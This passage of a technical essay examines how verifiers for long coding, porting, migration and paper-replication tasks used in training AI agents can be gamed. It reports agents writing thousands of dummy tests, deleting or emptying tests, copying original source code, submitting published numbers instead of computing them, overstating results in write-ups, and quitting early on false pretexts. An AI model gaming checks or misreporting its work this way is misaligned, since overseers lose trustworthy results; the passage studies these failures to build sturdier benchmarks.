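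Copying an existing solution undermines training for persistence because it earns the same reward as hours of work and is less likely to fail. If the model copies in some attempts and builds the feature in others, training will tend to favour copying. Badertdinov and colleagues install the dependencies in advance so that tests can run without downloads, which makes offline training easier. Reflection deletes the project history after the starting point. When it has removed a feature itself, it also scans the sandbox for surviving copies and has other agents try to recover the feature. None of these measures can remove a solution that the model remembers.

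### Vague instructions and tests tied to one implementation

Developers write pull request descriptions for colleagues who know the project and can read the code, so the descriptions may leave out facts that an agent needs. The tests can be a worse problem, because their author usually had the finished code at hand and may have called an internal function by a name that the instruction doesn't give. An agent that builds the right feature but names the function differently then fails the tests.

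According to Zeng and colleagues, the annotators who helped create SWE-bench Verified flagged 38.3% of the tasks they sampled for unclear instructions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Larger features create more opportunities for both problems because they have more requirements that may be missing from the instructions and more tests that may depend on an arbitrary choice.

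Badertdinov and colleagues have three models read each issue, and they keep the issue only if all three models rate it clear enough. When the researchers compared one such model with human annotators, the annotators agreed with 83% of its warnings, but it caught only 10% of the issues they had marked as unclear. Using three models should catch more unclear issues, but the filter probably still misses many.

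A model that writes the instruction from the code change can supply the missing details, but it may also reveal the solution. Badertdinov and colleagues tested 509 instructions that a model had written with access to the change. A judge found that 23.0% revealed some implementation detail absent from a reference description, and 2.4% explicitly revealed the solution. The same risk arises when Marathoner's pipeline, as a last resort, uses an instruction written from the change.

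When tests expect particular names, they add a list of the functions and classes the tests call. They also label tasks that have hidden naming requirements, depend on outside web pages or have tests that fail because of unrelated code. In a small sample, five models solved 26–34% of the clean tasks within three attempts and 4–8% of the labelled ones. The two groups had similar numbers of changed lines and files, so the size of the change probably doesn't explain the difference.

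To check for the same fault, Reflection has an agent read the instruction and the repository and, where practical, write an alternative solution that satisfies both. If the verifier rejects this solution, Reflection discards the task as unfair. A companion judge checks for the opposite fault, tests that accept incomplete work. Zou and colleagues state the underlying rule that the test data may stay hidden, but the verifier may not score any requirement that the agent has no way to discover.

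Zeng and colleagues avoid much of the problem by deriving the instruction and the verifier from the same published source, such as a language specification, and by testing almost entirely through the program's external interface. The agent can then organize its code in any way. This works well for interpreters, databases and network protocols, which often have public specifications and official test suites, but an ordinary pull request usually has neither.

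## Migrations, ports and re-implementations checked against an original

Tests from a pull request cover only what its author thought to check, and they may depend on names that the instruction never gives. Differential testing can avoid both problems when the task is to write a program that behaves like one that already works. The verifier runs both programs on the same input and compares the results. The original supplies the expected answer for any input, and the new program can have any internal design.

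Suppose a small Python program converts seconds into hours, minutes and seconds, and the task is to port it to Rust. The agent translates the arithmetic line by line.

| Input | Python original | Rust port |
|---|---|---|
| 3725 | 1h 2m 5s | 1h 2m 5s |
| 60 | 0h 1m 0s | 0h 1m 0s |
| 0 | 0h 0m 0s | 0h 0m 0s |
| −5 | -1h 59m 55s | 0h 0m -5s |

When a port is checked against the original program, the original provides the expected outputs, but someone still has to choose the inputs. A Rust port of a Python program can match on every input a tester would naturally try and still fail on negative numbers, because Python's integer division rounds down and Rust's rounds towards zero. A script that compares the two programs on random integers, including negative ones, would find a mismatch almost at once, even if the tester didn't know about the rounding difference. If the script used only positive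 integers, it could run a million comparisons without finding the fault.

The original's output also counts as correct even when it isn't sensible. If the original prints minus five seconds as "-1h 59m 55s", a port that prints "-5s" fails.

Some differences between a port and its original don't matter, such as the time printed on a page. For SWE-Marathon's port of a Ruby blog to Rust, Desai and colleagues run the two versions side by side. Their verifier removes changing fields from the data and compares the structure of each web page instead of its exact text. These allowances make the check fairer, but each one can also hide a real difference.

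### Replication training

In June 2025, Mechanize, a company that builds environments for reinforcement learning, proposed training models on this kind of task at very large scale. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that reinforcement learning still relies on a small number of narrow tasks, and that the resulting skills generalize poorly. They suggest that existing software could supply the missing variety, much as a huge and varied body of text gave the language model GPT-3 its general abilities.

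In *replication training*, each task consists of a detailed specification and a reference implementation, and the model must write a program that behaves identically to the reference. The first tasks would be command-line tools for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, followed by websites, professional software and games.

Barnett and colleagues expect such tasks to train a model to read long instructions accurately, carry them out without errors, recover from earlier mistakes and keep up its performance over work that might take a person a month. They also expect it to learn resilience, meaning that it wouldn't settle too early for a solution that merely looks "good enough".

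Barnett and colleagues estimate that matching the computing budgets of frontier pretraining would take tasks that people would need about 10,000 years to do. They scale up from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems, which amount to about six years of human work. With a thousand times as much computing, and each task reused as often as before, the total would be about 6,000 years. They treat 10,000 only as the right order of magnitude.

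They concede that comprehensive tests are hard to write and take substantial engineering effort. They also have a commercial interest in the proposal, which ends with an advertisement for engineers to build such environments. A month earlier, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) had predicted a shortage of realistic environments and said that Mechanize's immediate goal was to remove it.

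The claim about resilience is a prediction, not based on a training experiment. It does fit the incentive that an outcome reward creates, because an agent with time left loses nothing by trying to fix a known mismatch. That incentive disappears once the agent can't find any more mismatches, even if some remain.

### Rebuilding a program without its source code

The research group Epoch AI developed the benchmark *MirrorCode* with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Agents must rebuild 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. They can run each original program with any arguments but cannot read its code. They also get documentation and example tests, but no internet access.

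Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the copy must print exactly the same text as the original on all of them. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, so an agent that only stores the expected outputs will fail. Scoring runs in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original, so a "copy" that secretly calls the original will also fail. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times without ending the attempt.

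In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that at least one attempt reproduced the original perfectly for 17 of the 25 programs, and that the best attempt passed over 99% of the tests for four more.

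Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Epoch AI's announcement describes the task as solved, but a footnote explains that the best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rare case in a command for editing dates. Even these copies would have scored zero in training with an all-or-nothing reward.

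Epoch AI has since moved its leaderboard to the 15 larger programs, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. The new scores aren't comparable with those from June, and Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved. The June scores are also a poor guide to today's models, because scores on SWE-Marathon rose quickly in the following months.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the same kind of task on 200 programs, but hides all the tests. An agent wrote the tests by probing each original program, with a median of 770 per program. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested had fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

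The agents were allowed 1,000 steps and six hours, but Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls to the model and GPT-5.4 only 16, so most attempts probably ended because the agent chose to submit. In MirrorCode, by contrast, an agent can see which visible tests still fail, which gives it a reason to continue. That may explain part of the gap between Opus 4.7's results on the two benchmarks, but they also differ in their programs and budgets. Making more calls didn't guarantee a better result, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 and did worse than Opus 4.7.

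Hiding the tests was still fair, because the agent could run the original to discover any behaviour the tests checked. Yang and colleagues also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option.

Blocking the internet was justified. When agents had access but were told not to cheat, a panel of model judges flagged three of four models for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40–57% of those models' tasks, so detecting this kind of copying afterwards is unreliable. Epoch AI also considers it likely that models saw the original MirrorCode programs during pretraining. Memorization may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the results, because agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they did show signs of having memorized.

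Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which presents a revised set of 50 such tasks, argues for using them in training because a large set of behavioural tests can reward partial progress, so the model can learn from attempts that never fully pass. But rewarding the share of tests passed weakens the incentive to persist, since an agent that stops at 2,000 of 2,001 tests gets nearly full marks.

### Ports in SWE-Marathon

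SWE-Marathon's ports include programs much larger than gotree. As in MirrorCode, the agent must write the new program in a specified language, whereas in ProgramBench the agent chooses the language.

| Task | Scale | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, from Go to Rust | About 216,000 lines in the reference solution | About 3,600 integration tests |
| Java language server, built in Rust | 12 kinds of request on 1,007 Java files | 68,186 responses compared with an existing server's |
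| BioFabric, a tool for drawing networks, from Java to Rust | About 70,000 lines of Java | About 560 tests, with output files that must match byte for byte |
| Blog, from Ruby to Rust | About 4,000 lines of Ruby | 22 checks, 2,000 recorded requests and a test with 30 simultaneous users |

A language server gives a code editor information about code, such as where a function is defined. The agent's version must return the same results as Eclipse JDT-LS, an established server for Java, without forwarding requests to it or looking up stored results. The 68,186 comparisons cover only 12 kinds of request, so many of them exercise the same code. The verifier adds hidden Java files to catch a server that works only on the files the agent has seen.

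The Kubernetes port relies on a fixed suite of Rust tests instead of comparisons with the running Go original. The port passes if at least 3,000 tests succeed and none fail. Without the minimum, an agent could pass by deleting every test that failed. The minimum probably explains why the agent that gave up on the port wrote 3,005 dummy tests. Empty tests count toward the minimum just as real ones do, so the verifier needs other checks.

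Desai and colleagues found that attempts to cheat were concentrated in tasks that reconstruct existing software. In these tasks, an agent can copy, wrap or look up the original that its work is checked against. The researchers ban these shortcuts task by task. For example, the replacement for the Ruby blog may not forward requests to Ruby or contain a Ruby interpreter.

### Upgrading a version without deleting the tests

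A migration changes what a program is built on but not how it behaves. In a version upgrade, the program moves to a newer release of the same language, and the project's own tests record how it should behave. An agent can get those tests to pass by fixing the code or by removing whatever fails.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MigrationBench*, collected 5,102 projects written for Java 8 and set agents to move them to Java 17. A minimal migration has to meet four conditions:

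- The project builds and all its tests pass under Java 17.
- The compiled files are in Java 17's format, which shows that the agent didn't leave the compiler set to Java 8.
- The names of the test methods are the same as before, so the agent can't rename or delete a test.
- The number of tests that run hasn't fallen, so the agent can't switch tests off in the build settings.

These rules protect the list of tests but not their contents, so an agent could keep a test's name, empty its body and still meet all four conditions. The tests may also cover very little, since the median project in the full set has only two tests.

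A maximal migration must also update the project's dependencies to their latest major versions. On 300 harder projects, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of minimal migrations but only 15.3% of maximal ones. Its instructions didn't mention updating dependencies and allowed it to stop once the build and tests succeeded. Liu and colleagues also set up versions of the agent to handle dependencies, and these completed up to 53.3% of maximal migrations. Much of the agent's apparent failure to finish came from how its instructions defined a completed migration.

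*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses a different safeguard based on test coverage, the share of lines of code that the tests run. It selects 228 projects that build on Java 8 but not on Java 17 and have at least 50% coverage. After the migration, the original tests must pass unmodified, and coverage, which usually falls if an agent deletes tests, may not drop by more than five percentage points.

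May and colleagues examined 50 migration attempts to set the limit. Honest changes lowered the share by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than five points came from cheating. But many cheating attempts lowered it by less than five points, so the rule catches only the clearer cases.

The rule won't always catch deleted features, though May and colleagues expect it to catch those as well. For example, if a project's tests run 600 of its 1,000 lines and the agent deletes a 200-line feature that no test touches and no other code needs, the tests then run 600 of 800 lines. The share of lines run rises from 60% to 75%, and every test still passes. A verifier could catch the deletion by also comparing the program's features, such as its commands and public functions, before and after the migration.

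### Replacing a framework when the old code already passes

When a task is to replace a framework or a whole language, the expected answers are recorded from the original program, so the unchanged original gets a perfect score on any number of behavioural tests. The do-nothing check that exposes broken pull-request tasks would therefore reject every task of this kind.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks separately whether the migration took place. Its 20 tasks include rewriting C libraries in Rust and replacing the framework behind a web application, with time limits of 6 to 30 hours. A model first compares the old and new code to answer a list of questions about that project. It judges each question three times, the majority verdict counts, and it must cite evidence for every failure. If any part of the old technology remains where it shouldn't, the submission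 scores zero.

The submission must then pass all the fixed behavioural checks for its task, which total 130,118 across the 20 tasks. If it does, six other agents each get an hour to find an input on which the old and new programs differ. Five search an assigned area and the sixth can look anywhere. An agent must show a difference with a test that passes on the original, fails on the new version, and gives the same result three times. A submission that reaches this stage starts with 0.4 points and gains 0.1 for each agent that finds no difference.

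Of 520 attempts by eight models, 340 completed the migration, and 88 of those also passed all the fixed checks. The six agents then found differences from the original in 60 of the 88 and none in the other 28. Each task had more than 6,000 fixed checks on average, yet they missed faults in about two thirds of the programs that passed them. Some of these differences may be too obscure to matter to any user, but each one is real and repeatable.

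Another 30 attempts preserved the old behaviour but hadn't completed the migration. Without the separate audit, they would have passed the fixed checks.

Of the 340 completed migrations, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed them all. The agents couldn't see those checks, but they had the original program and could have compared it with their own on as many inputs as they liked. The scores don't show whether they stopped comparing too soon or ran out of time.

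Some evidence suggests that more comparison with the original helps. *T2J-BENCH* (2026) covers 63 migrations from PyTorch to JAX, two machine-learning frameworks. A harness that used the PyTorch original for self-checking raised Claude Opus 5's average score from 0.649 to 0.723, compared with 0.980 for the reference solutions. The final verifier doesn't have PyTorch installed, so a submission that still depends on PyTorch can't run.

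*XStack* (2026) applies a similar ban to machine-learning projects that must move to new hardware as well as a new framework. It grades each migration on whether it reproduces the original project's result. This suits software whose calculations may differ slightly between machines, but a single final result is easier to fake than thousands of outputs. Some agents submitted the published number instead of producing it, and the benchmark's checks detected this.

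### Is exact copying too artificial?

The main objection to training on such tasks is that exact copying is unusual work and has a clearer end point than most programming. Most programmers have to work out what somebody wants and decide when the result is good enough. Barnett and colleagues accept that replication is somewhat artificial. In their earlier essay, Erdil and colleagues note that it is hard to grade an agent on vague customer requests or on how easy its code will be to maintain. ProgramBench's agents tended to put a whole program into one file, with longer functions than human developers write, and a comparison of outputs doesn't penalize this. An agent trained only on copying might learn to persist until two outputs match without learning when to stop if there is nothing to match.

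Copying an existing program isolates careful, sustained execution, because the original settles what the program should do. An agent can't fail by misjudging what a customer wants, but it still has to do the long work of reproducing every detail and finding its own mistakes. Some of this work is also in demand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

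It is also harder for the agent to tell when it has finished than the objection implies. The verifier checks whether every hidden comparison matches, but the agent has to decide which inputs to try and when it has tried enough. An engineer checking a new feature has to make much the same decision, but without an original to consult.

None of this work tests whether persistence learned from copying carries over to other tasks. Mechanize's essay proposes a training method but reports no trained model, and the benchmarks from MirrorCode to *XStack* only test models that are already trained. Yang and colleagues say their pipeline can also generate training tasks, and Liu and colleagues released records of their agents' attempts partly for use in training. Researchers could test transfer directly by training one copy of a model on replication tasks and another on equally long feature requests,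 then comparing when each stops on tasks that have no original to copy.

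## Paper replications and other research tasks

A verifier has less to check against when an agent reproduces a research paper than when it copies a program. The paper describes an experiment and its results but usually leaves out details that the agent has to work out. The verifier can check whether the agent's code runs, whether it carries out the paper's method, and whether it produces the reported result within some tolerance. Any of these checks can pass while another fails.

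| Code runs | Method matches | Result matches | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | The agent wrote the experiment correctly, but the script stops because a dataset is missing |
| Yes | No | Yes | The script prints numbers copied from the paper |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent trained the model too briefly, or the paper reported a lucky run |

An agent can also get the right result by the wrong method without copying anything. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a figure in which trained neural networks produce a regular signal. Training failed at first, so the agent used starting values and extra training objectives to steer the network towards the signal, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result.

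### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's replication benchmark, applies all three checks. Agents try to replicate 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected for special presentation in 2024. The benchmark excludes papers that needed several machines, closed models or new human participants. Each replication would take a human expert at least several days.

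The agent receives the paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. It must write all the code itself and submit it with a script that runs every experiment. It may browse the internet but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A search of the logs found 10 violations in 646 attempts, and those attempts scored zero.

The score comes from a *rubric*, a tree of requirements that Starace and colleagues wrote with one of each paper's authors. The top of the tree is the whole replication, the next level is the paper's main contributions, and the lowest level is single requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Each of these scores 1 or 0, and each part higher up scores the weighted average of the parts directly below it. Suppose one experiment has a code requirement with weight 2, and an execution and a result requirement with weight 1 each. An agent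 that only gets the code right scores 0.5 for that experiment. If the experiment carries 60% of the paper's weight, it adds 0.3 to the final score.

When the agent finishes, its files are copied to a fresh machine with one GPU, which runs the script from the beginning for up to 12 hours. This makes it harder to pass off stored numbers as results. However, the judge marks each result using only the script, its log and the files that the run produced, not the rest of the source code. If that code writes out a stored number, only the separate check of the method is likely to catch it. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, so few of them can have run substantial experiments.

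Human grading took tens of hours per paper, so a language model, o3-mini, judges each requirement. Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand to measure the model's accuracy. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed requirements, was 0.83. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.

| Requirement | Number | Judge's F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score | Best human attempts (three papers) |
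|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code implements the method | 3,674 | 0.72 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| Experiment runs | 4,076 | 0.82 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Result matches | 566 | 0.94 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score in the main test, 21.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%. Nearly all of Claude's points came from code that looked right but never produced the paper's results, and the judge is least accurate on the requirements that earned those points.

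Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, saying that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Most of the agents that stopped early wrongly said that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. Starace and colleagues then removed the command for ending the attempt and told the agent to take one small step at a time. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The experiment changed both the prompt and the ability to stop, so it can't separate their effects. Extra time alone helped o1 little, as it scored only 26.0% with 36 hours.

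Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers. On the three papers with complete data, their best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. This comparison favours the humans because their score counts only the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's is an average. o1 led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

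These scores are for models from early 2025 or before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research have improved fast since then, so PaperBench's figures are now more useful for understanding how replications fail than for estimating how often they do.

A 12-hour PaperBench attempt by o1 cost about $400, and grading it cost another $66. Eight attempts at one paper, a typical group for GRPO, would therefore cost about $3,700. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades the code without running it, which cuts the grading cost to about $10. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (0.48), and in training, an agent rewarded only for its code would have no reason to get its experiments working. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used part of this cheaper version and stopped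 its baseline agents after an hour, because PaperBench's agents had improved little after the first hour.

### When the agent gets the original code

CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, sets a task that is easier to check. As Starace and colleagues point out, it gives the agent the paper's own code repository. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results, and a program can score the answers. The method needs little judging because the paper's authors wrote the code.

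This makes tasks like CORE-Bench's much better suited to an outcome reward, but they train fewer skills. An agent can learn to keep working through missing libraries and broken scripts, but it gets no practice at turning a vague description into an experiment. As a compromise, some benchmarks give the agent most of a working implementation and use ordinary tests to check the code it writes for the missing parts.

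### How close is close enough?

Two correct versions of an experiment can give different numbers, because training a model involves random choices. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the paper reports one run. The difference between that run and one correct replication has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a checker with a tolerance of one point would reject a correct replication about 16% of the time.

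A tolerance of two points would almost never do so. But if the paper's new method improves accuracy by only 1.5 points over the old one, an agent that implements only the old method would pass about three times in four. When the effect is this small, no tolerance on a single run can be both fair and strict. Repeating the experiment helps but takes more compute. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* ran each solution 200 times, which reduces random error to about a fourteenth of a single run's.

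PaperBench sometimes checks for a pattern instead of an exact number. For example, one requirement is that removing a certain term lowers the average score for every model and dataset in the experiment. Differences in hardware and random choices can change the exact figures without changing the pattern, and the pattern is closer to what the paper claims.

### Pass marks and open-ended scores

In many research tasks, the agent has to improve a metric rather than match a published result. SWE-Marathon sets a pass mark for such tasks. In one, the agent must train a language model of at most 32 MB that scores below 0.983 bits per byte on unseen text. This score measures how well the model predicts the text, and lower is better. In another, the agent must train a Llama model with about a billion parameters to score at least 0.45 on a test of following instructions.

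With a pass mark of 0.983, where lower is better, an agent gains nothing by submitting at 0.984 with hours left or by continuing after it reaches 0.982. The pass mark also clearly defines premature termination as submitting above 0.983 when the agent could still have got below it in time.

FrontierSWE, a benchmark that Proximal released in April 2026, includes tasks whose scores can keep rising. Agents worked on the benchmark's tasks for 11 hours on average and solved almost none, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. Prime Intellect, which builds training environments, helped design a task in which agents speed up part of an IBM language model. The agent's version must first match the original's outputs on hidden inputs. The verifier then compares its speed with that of a hidden version that engineers had optimized.

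Only two attempts came close to the engineers' version. No final submission used the lowest-level methods of programming the GPU, although the environment allowed them, and Prime Intellect considers this one of the clearest places where agents could have gone further. But with no pass mark, it's hard to say that they gave up. An agent can nearly always gain a little more, so whether it stopped too soon depends on whether the remaining gain was worth the extra hours. The second version of the benchmark, released in September, has 34 tasks, including training a model to forecast the weather. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page, agents get up to 20 hours per task and a score from 0 to 100%, averaged over five attempts.

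Open-ended scores are very useful for training because GRPO can still favour the better attempts when none would have reached a pass mark. But GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so eight attempts that score between 60.0% and 60.2% get advantages as large as eight that score between 40% and 80%. If the small differences are noise, the update reinforces attempts that scored higher only by chance.

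Noise also affects pass-or-fail grading, mainly when results are close to the pass mark. One SWE-Marathon task is to speed up a calculation from AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, and the limit is 10,400 microseconds. If an agent's code takes 10,500 microseconds on average and single timings have a standard deviation of 100, it will pass by luck about one time in six. An agent could also learn to exploit the noise by submitting repeatedly, where the rules allow it, or by training many models and keeping the one with the luckiest score.

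### Research without a known answer

Research is harder to check when no one has told the agent what to find. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by Epoch AI that still has a numerical target. Agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent paper's, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Among the models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task.

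The agents' write-ups overstated these results. A reward based on the write-up would therefore have favoured exaggeration, but Epoch AI could measure how well each method worked. The test covers only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do on others.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had no such number in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use on each question and a separate GPU budget. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

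Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that could not have settled the question. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and ended it after five. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

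These agents were persistent in the sense that they kept running experiments and revising for days, but they didn't return to the hard question when an easier paper wasn't good enough. A verifier that only checked whether the code ran and the numbers could be reproduced would not have detected this, because the agents provided a script that reproduced all their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking.

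Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the first harness caused them.

### Training on replications

Most public evidence on research tasks comes from testing finished models, but Falck and colleagues trained an agent on such tasks. They made 310 tasks from 100 papers. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and asked the agent to reproduce it. They used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, an agent based on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6. Faraday directs the experiment and can hand coding work to a stronger agent, Codex.

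Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. A second model then spends up to ten minutes inspecting the agent's code and comparing the agent's figure with the original. It scores the work from 0 to 1 on five criteria: the figure's resemblance to the original, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget, and honesty. The reward is the average of the five scores. Most tasks are too large to repeat in full, so the rubric gives credit for a faithful smaller version.

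Faraday scored higher than the untrained Qwen model in the same harness, on both the training tasks and 68 held-out ones, so the gain came from training. It also beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks. But the judge that gave these scores also supplied the training reward, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Human experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, but all 41 were chosen because the judge had scored Faraday well ahead.

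The attempts were limited to 30 minutes for most of the training and an hour towards the end. Falck and colleagues also gave Faraday eight replications with up to eight hours and eight GPUs each, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on five of them. This is weak evidence that the skills carry over to longer work, because there was only one attempt per task. The scores measure the quality of the replications, not whether training made Faraday less likely to stop early.

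Judge error was a serious obstacle because two gradings of the same attempt can differ, and when a group's attempts are similar, that difference can decide which ones GRPO reinforces. Falck and colleagues averaged three gradings per attempt. They also had the judge divide credit among the agent's steps. When they removed this step-level credit late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 updates. The judge gave most of the credit to early and middle steps, whereas Marathoner adds a bonus for useful work in the second half of an attempt.

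Averaging removes random error but not consistent bias. On ten tasks chosen because this judge disagreed with a simpler one, the judge's rankings from two separate gradings had a correlation of 0.66, but their correlation with human experts' rankings was only 0.19. The experts' rankings also correlated weakly with one another (0.30), so part of the problem is that people differ about what makes a good replication.

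Rubric rewards are easier to apply to text. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses GRPO to train agents on a weighted average of rubric scores, much like the average at one level of PaperBench's tree. The agents write research reports from sources they look up, so the judge doesn't have to check whether an experiment was actually run.

Another difficulty is that the paper often states the result the agent is supposed to find. Removing the figure helps, but the text may still give the numbers, and a model may remember a famous paper from pretraining. Falck and colleagues changed the dataset or the claim so that the published result was no longer the answer. Their judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 such tasks. But the changed claims were usually the reverse of what the paper had found. If the paper was right, a properly run experiment should contradict the new claim, which makes a high score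 hard to interpret.

The same problem arises with real papers whose results don't replicate. An agent that does everything right and reports a different result may score worse than one that keeps adjusting the experiment until the expected figure appears. Falck and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing well-regarded papers. They say a larger collection would need judges that can recognize when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that report it honestly. A verifier without that ability would train agents to keep adjusting experiments until they match the paper.

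GPU time limits how far developers can lengthen these tasks, since the experiments need GPUs on top of those that run and train the agent. Each of Faraday's updates used 80 attempts, and each attempt had up to an hour on a seventh of a GPU, so the experiments for one update took at most about 11 GPU-hours. If each attempt had PaperBench's 12 hours on a whole GPU, they could take 960 GPU-hours. A single attempt at an open-ended task can take even more. The longest of Prime Intellect's 153 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model ran for eight days on eight GPUs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours.

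## What a multi-hour attempt costs

The developer pays once to build or buy a task, then pays on each attempt for the text the model writes, for re-reading the record of its earlier work, for the sandbox and for grading. Research experiments also need GPUs of their own. Training hardware may stand idle while the slowest attempts finish, which adds to the cost. Most published estimates cover only one or two of these costs, which is partly why they differ so widely.

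### Mechanize's estimate and a lower one

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (August 2025) estimated how much a developer would spend on computing for each training task. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified averaged about 20,000 tokens, and attempts at the newest training tasks about 100,000. Lengths were growing roughly fivefold a year, so they expected attempts to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced tokens at $15 per million, Grok 4's list price for output, and assumed 64 attempts at each task, the group size used for DeepSeek-R1.

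- One attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50
- One training run: $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480
- Five training runs: $480 × 5 = $2,400

The last step is included because developers reuse tasks in both experimental and final training runs. The assumption of five uses is meant to be conservative.

Using the market price makes sense only if the chips running training attempts would otherwise have served paying customers. If the developer has spare capacity, its cost is closer to what it pays for chips and electricity, which is lower because the market price includes a profit margin.

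In an online discussion, one critic of the estimate put the cost of a long rollout at only $0.10 to $1. At 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, each task would cost $10 to $1,000. The critic argued that list prices could easily be three times a company's own computing cost, and that companies also train on many smaller tasks.

Removing a threefold markup would cut $7.50 to $2.50, which doesn't close the gap. At $5 per million tokens, $0.10 buys 20,000 tokens and $1 buys 200,000, so the rest of the disagreement is about how long a typical attempt is. The critic accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks.

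### What developers pay for a task

Erdil and colleagues concluded that a developer spending $2,400 on computing for a task shouldn't buy a poor $100 task to save money. They predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, which would benefit Mechanize's own business. The critic thought this prediction overstated average spending at least tenfold.

In early 2026, in a project with Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and environment companies about task prices. The usual range was $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Exclusive rights to a task or environment made it four to five times more expensive. The usual range is wide enough to fit either forecast, and the interviews took place before 2026 ended.

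Developers still spend far more on computing than on tasks. According to press reports that Barber and Denain cite, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026 was about $19 billion. The companies differ in size, but not by enough to explain the gap.

Long tasks probably belong near the top of the price range or above it. A SWE-Marathon task takes an estimated 40 to 400 hours of expert work, so a hand-written reference solution would cost $4,000 to $40,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Desai and colleagues also had to test each task. They typically ran three pilot attempts with leading models, read the logs for faults in the task, and had another agent look for ways to cheat. A task built from a pull request avoids the largest of these costs because its solution already exists.

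### Why token counts differ so much

The median attempt at SWE-Marathon used 7.6 million tokens, the mean was 27.2 million, and the largest was 877.4 million. Across all attempts, the models read 36.3 billion tokens and wrote 192.7 million, about 0.5% of the total. Most of what they read was repeated, because the harness resends the instructions, tool descriptions and earlier output with every call to the model.

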